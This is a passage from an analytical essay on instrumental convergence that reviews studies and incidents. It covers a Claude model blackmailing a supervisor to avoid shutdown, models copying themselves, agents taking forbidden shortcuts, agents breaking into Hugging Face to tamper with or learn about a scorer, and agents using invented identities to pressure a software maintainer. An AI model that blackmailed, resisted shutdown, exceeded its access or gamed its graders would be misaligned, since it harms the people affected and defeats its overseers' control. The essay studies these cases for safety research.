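Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more alarming result in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In the scenario Thorstad recounts, a Claude 4 model had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

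Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for this. Models sometimes used blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, with no conflict between their goals and the company's. Warnings in the prompt against harmful behaviour did not reliably stop them. The study is therefore better evidence than the maths task that a threat to a model can itself affect what it does.

The experiments by Lynch and colleagues are weaker evidence about why models behave badly. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out that Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, and openly listed the adjustments. This is a reasonable way to show that safeguards can fail, but it makes causes hard to identify. Suppose researchers write a scenario with a threat to the model, see no blackmail, and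 keep changing other details until some appears. They then remove the threat, and blackmail becomes rarer. The drop may not reflect self-preservation, because the researchers chose the other details for producing blackmail in combination with the threat. Almost any change to the scenario might have had the same effect.

Another 2025 study, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* by He, Li and colleagues, introduced a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 series, pursue instrumental goals more than models trained with human feedback. Direct reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, while training with human feedback rewards replies that people rate highly. In one reported case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself.

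The comparison by He and colleagues is relevant because rewards for finishing long tasks could give a model both more reach and a longer horizon. But they compared finished models that also differ in other ways, including how much they reason before answering, so a difference between the groups could have several causes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) later surveyed such tests and classed InstrumentalEval as measuring a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. A model that can write a good plan for copying itself may not be inclined to carry it out.

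### When the forbidden option is useful

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested how often models take such steps in ordinary work, without a dramatic story. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent could cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without approval, or keep its machine running by interfering with the controls that were about to decommission it.

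Each task ran in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. The differences between the versions help separate the possible causes.

| Change to the task | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|
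| Block the official procedure | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Permit the shortcut | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Make the rule against it vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| Say that success is critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Keep the shortcut permitted but make it useless | 8.1% | 0.5% |

The last row is the most informative because permission stayed the same, but the agents almost stopped taking the shortcut once it no longer helped with the task. They were therefore sensitive to what the act would achieve, as an agent with reach would be. The first row supports the same conclusion, since the largest increase came when the shortcut was the only way to succeed. Even then, agents declined it in 173 of 210 runs and mostly left the task unfinished. When safe measures left a shortfall of 500 credits in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall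 and stopped.

In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the transcripts supported, the agent had tried the official procedure first. This looks more like improvisation than a plan to gain power, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. Their tasks were also short, so an agent had little opportunity to build up resources for later. The study shows that usefulness for the present task matters, which is the narrow kind of convergence, but not whether a longer horizon would add more.

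Järviniemi and colleagues tested a wider range of causes by varying twelve features of eleven simulated workplaces in random combinations. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six of the features, which they called strategic, affect whether breaking the rules would serve a goal. These included a stated goal, a conflict with people's goals, a threat to the AI, and whether breaking the rules would work. The other six included irrelevant filler text, the date, and instructions about acting independently or avoiding misaligned behaviour.

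The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. The four features with the largest effects were stated goals, conflicts between goals, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. Threats to the AI and whether the act would work were not among them. This is some evidence against the view that models calculate how each act would affect their survival. It is not decisive, because the researchers acknowledge that dividing the features into strategic and non-strategic was a judgement call, and instructions against misaligned behaviour could also work by changing what the model is trying to achieve.

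*SchemeArena* (2026) also found that agents schemed far more often when they had an explicit long-term goal than when they did not. A possible reason is that a goal about the future gives a model reasons to scheme that a bare task does not. But the model may also take the goal as a sign of what sort of character it is supposed to be, and scheme to fit that character.

### Imitation of human text

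A language model learns from text in which people fear death, protect their friends and blackmail their enemies, and from many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. If an email assistant finds in the same inbox that it will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that someone is having an affair, blackmail is the obvious way to continue the story. The model could produce it for that reason, without comparing plans by their consequences and without needing strong search or reach.

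Research on *peer preservation*, in which models act to protect other models from shutdown, makes this explanation more plausible. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of California researchers suggested models may be following patterns from human data, such as people's instinct to protect loved ones or strangers. They also suggested that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Saving another model doesn't help a model survive, and it helps with the task only if the task requires the other model. Calculated self-interest therefore explains this behavior less well than it explains the blackmail.

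But imitation alone doesn't easily explain the results of *Instrumental Choices*. Saying that success was critical made the task more dramatic but didn't make shortcuts more common, and also adding an existential threat made almost no difference. Making the shortcut useless hardly changed the story, but models then almost never took it. A defender of the imitation explanation could reply that people also take shortcuts mainly when they help, so a good imitator would do the same. In that case, imitation and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations, because the model would have learned to choose actions for their effects by copying people who do.

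A better test would use a task for which the two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose another program processes an agent's results only after the agent's machine shuts down, so the agent can finish its task only by allowing the shutdown. An agent that reasons about the task should shut down early, while one that imitates characters who resist being shut down should still delay. Varying the wording of the threat would also help, since machines in stories react more strongly to being "killed" than to a routine restart, although the effect on the task is the same.

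Imitation matters for safety even if no goal lies behind it, because an agent that sends a blackmail email only to fit the scenario can still do harm. However, if imitation is the main cause, different training text or a different role might remove the behaviour without shortening the agent's time horizon, and stronger search would not necessarily make it more common.

### Stronger models with the same tools

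AISI compared GPT-6 Astra with two earlier, weaker OpenAI models in the same simulated security test, which had rules about which systems were in scope. It recorded how often each model completed an unrequested attack on software outside that scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. No real systems were involved, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

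Separate tests confirm that Astra is much better at this kind of work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest simulated network, while Sol succeeded in none. Astra completed 11 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, though a set-up error had given it more access at the start than AISI intended.

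This fits the hypothesis that strength makes drives more common once a system can affect the world. It also fits a duller explanation, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

A difference in skill could explain the published figures even if Astra and Sol broke the rules equally often. If both models had made an attempt in 32% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 91% of its attempts and Sol in 20%, the results would have been almost exactly the same as those published. However, AISI says that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Palisade's measure had the same weakness, since it counted a model as resisting only if the model managed to answer more questions,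 and a less skilled model might have tried to resist and failed.

AISI also measured rule-breaking that takes less skill. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model had to find a hidden string by an approved route, and AISI recorded how often it tried a shortcut or a forbidden action instead. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol. AISI calls this cheating but says the word needn't imply an intent to deceive. The rates did not rise steadily from model to model, and Sol's was only 1.2 percentage points above GPT-5.5's, although Sol completed some attacks in the other test and GPT-5.5 completed none. Järviniemi and colleagues also found no trend in how strongly strategic features affected more capable models, apart from some evidence that they were more sensitive to goal conflicts.

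Astra and Sol differ in more than strength. OpenAI says in its system card that it changed Astra's training to improve the model's alignment, from the choice of training text to the grading of its behaviour. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. If that is right, the AISI result may be specific to this kind of task, or the better alignment may have partly hidden the effect of greater strength.

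The test conditions differed slightly between models. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received that reply. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Clear instructions therefore had less effect here than in the DeepMind maths task. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

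## Cases in which a search for a score reached outside its task

In the tests with simulated offices and shutdown scripts, researchers decided in advance which forbidden acts a model could commit. Case reports describe searches that reached a high score by a route nobody had planned for. An experiment with ten transistors showed more than twenty years ago that such a search doesn't have to be powerful.

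### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. An evolutionary algorithm did the designing. It tested a set of designs, combined and altered the best ones, and then tested the results. Each design was a pattern of switch settings that connected the transistors on a board, and the program tried out every design as a real circuit instead of simulating it. For signals above 60 cycles per second, the score was

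score = *a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*t* − |*t* − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output signal, *f* is its average frequency, *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of 20 readings, *t* is the target of 25,000 cycles per second and *k* is a constant. The second part of the score is highest for a steady signal at the target frequency. The first part rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so the search needed something easier to improve first.

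Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The 20 readings took only two thousandths of a second, and the signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score.

The score doesn't depend on where a signal comes from. Like a score based on a solver's running time, it is technically a world-state objective with a very short horizon. The search was weak, with no model of radio and no plan. It could use the computers' signals because the tests took place in the same room. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, since whoever writes a simulation decides in advance what a circuit can respond to. If they are right, running the same algorithm in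 a simulator would remove its access to outside signals without weakening the search. They didn't run that comparison for the radio circuits.

Other circuits came to depend on nearby equipment. Some early ones worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, and some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. A planner that depended on the iron would have a reason to keep it connected. The circuits had no means of doing so, and each test lasted only about a hundredth of a second, so the algorithm never selected circuits for protecting the equipment they depended on.

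### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such dangerous activity, and it meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity that followed came from an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

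METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how a group of AI agents had acted. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared software service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the company's production systems and copied private data and code.

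An ExploitGym agent has to get its flag from another computer, so it must choose its earlier actions by what they change or reveal outside its final answer. This is true even though retrieving a flag looks like an output objective, since the correct string is fixed and the agent passes by submitting it. A SAT solver, by contrast, receives everything that determines the answer in its input. Tallinn raised the possibility of reaching outside in this way when he worried about an oracle whose calculation includes steps that act outside the machine. AlphaProof also works in many steps, but it doesn't have this problem because each step only adds to a proof.

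The agents' beliefs about the scorer widened their reach further. METR reconstructed the reasoning from their messages and written thoughts:

1. Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless for breaking into 30% to 40% of the target programs.
2. Within hours, agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct string without breaking into anything.
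3. From the paper describing the benchmark, they concluded that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.
4. They therefore looked for ways to falsify the record, swap the target program for an easier one or tamper with the grading.
5. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the scorer worked.

Their conclusion about the scorer was wrong:

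actual score = 1 if the flag is correct

believed score = 1 if the flag is correct *and* the record shows the intended method

The agents spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. Under the score they believed in, no honest record of an impossible task could pass, so they could succeed only by changing the target, the record or the scorer, which are all parts of the world. Their mistake was the opposite of the toy agent's, which failed to protect itself from a real danger because its model left out the off switch.

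A SAT solver given an impossible problem can still succeed by proving that no solution exists, but an ExploitGym agent could succeed only by producing a flag. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI gives much the same explanation. To METR, the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, and each could have several motives. It found that 97 sought the scorer's code, access to the scorer or information about it, 89 sought solutions or records of other runs, and 66 sought shared infrastructure or login credentials. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding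 solutions or records for about 30.

These figures are rough because METR's staff had no time to check the classifications in detail, and an agent might want another run's record either for its solution or for clues about the grading. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Still, the disagreement is about how far the agents reached. An agent that looks for a solution accepts the scorer as it is, while one that studies the scorer to fool it is trying to control how it is scored.

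Many more agents went outside their limits on harder tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. OpenAI set those budgets, so this is closer to a test of optimization strength than a comparison between different models would be. But a larger budget gives an agent more time both to think and to act, and either could explain the increase.

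Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The model may therefore have attacked Hugging Face partly out of a habit reinforced in training, without working out what the attack would achieve. This would fit METR's observation that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help and were looking for anything useful.

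### Runs on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet.

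In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

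OpenAI's agents had to break through controls to get to the internet, while AISI's agents already had access and didn't try to break out of their test environment. AISI's agents didn't need an elaborate theory of how they were scored to go outside their task. AISI says they were trying to solve the challenge they had been set, and that deceiving people was one of the ways they found to do it.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed in both places, but they can't be the whole explanation. In several AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding its limits. In other runs, agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and to what extent they believed the test was fictional. An agent that thinks the maintainer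 is part of the exercise may still be choosing its messages for their effect on him, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a real person.

### Possibility and frequency

The three searches have little in common apart from having gone outside the intended task.

| | Evolved circuit | Hugging Face incident | AISI's live-internet runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | A steady signal, as measured | A flag and, the agents believed, an acceptable record | Solving a security challenge |
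| **Available actions** | Switch settings | Computer commands, with internet access the agents gained themselves | Computer commands and open internet access |
| **Search** | Trial and selection, without planning | Language-model agents working together, some for days | Language-model agents, some reusing what others had left |
| **Resources sought** | None | Credentials, computing environments, administrator rights | Online identities and accounts |

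The evolved circuit shows that a weak search can exploit its surroundings when they affect the score. The Hugging Face incident shows that a capable agent can go outside its task even when asked only for a short string.

Neither case gives a reliable rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of the total. But of the 533 agents METR looked at that were already active there, over 90% quickly joined the attack. The 700 attackers are closer to one event that spread than to 700 separate decisions. The AISI runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI's simulated comparison of Astra with two weaker models is better suited to estimating rates.

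People notice these cases because something went wrong, and they rarely report equally strong searches that stay within their task. A collection of incidents will therefore make strong search look more dangerous than it is. It may also leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

The tools, instructions, training and strength all differed between the cases, so comparing them can't show which factor was responsible. A comparison within one case is more useful. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on how often models attacked systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler research set-up. This is evidence that strong search isn't enough to produce such attacks. However, the instructions and software changed together, and OpenAI had deactivated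 the research model, so the experiments may have used other models.

### Access for a task and a drive to keep it

One of the investigators wrote about the attack in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post suggested that the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish their task, with communication and concealment as useful steps. That would be the narrow kind of instrumental convergence, not a general tendency to collect resources or keep running regardless of the task.

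Hundreds of ExploitGym agents with different target programs sought the same credentials and access, as the convergence thesis predicts. But they were all trying to pass what they took to be the same kind of scorer. The incident therefore shows convergence between tasks, a much weaker result than convergence between unrelated final goals. How useful the access was also seems to have mattered. One agent that coordinated much of the work on the message board had others look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs. They found none, and the coordinating agent seemed to drop the effort, although METR notes that its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

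How the agents treated their own runs is evidence against a general drive to survive. Many volunteered for experiments that could crash their runs, to gather information for other agents. One agreed to end its run early despite a very large remaining budget, after reasoning that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. Another prepared its own experiment but removed it minutes before submitting because it might have kept the agent from passing. Both decisions fit the toy agent's calculation, in which continuing is worth only what the remaining steps can earn.

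That arithmetic doesn't explain why an agent with nothing left to gain would help the others. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers or the "collective". OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to the improvised message board. So the group could keep gathering information and access while individual agents gave up their runs.

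The incident offers little evidence about what agents would do with spare resources after succeeding. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, and many of the most important agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, before they found a way past the check they imagined. But on 19 July, agents in another evaluation, running on a different internal model, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the shared software service. Access can therefore build up over many short tasks even if no single agent has a drive to accumulate it.
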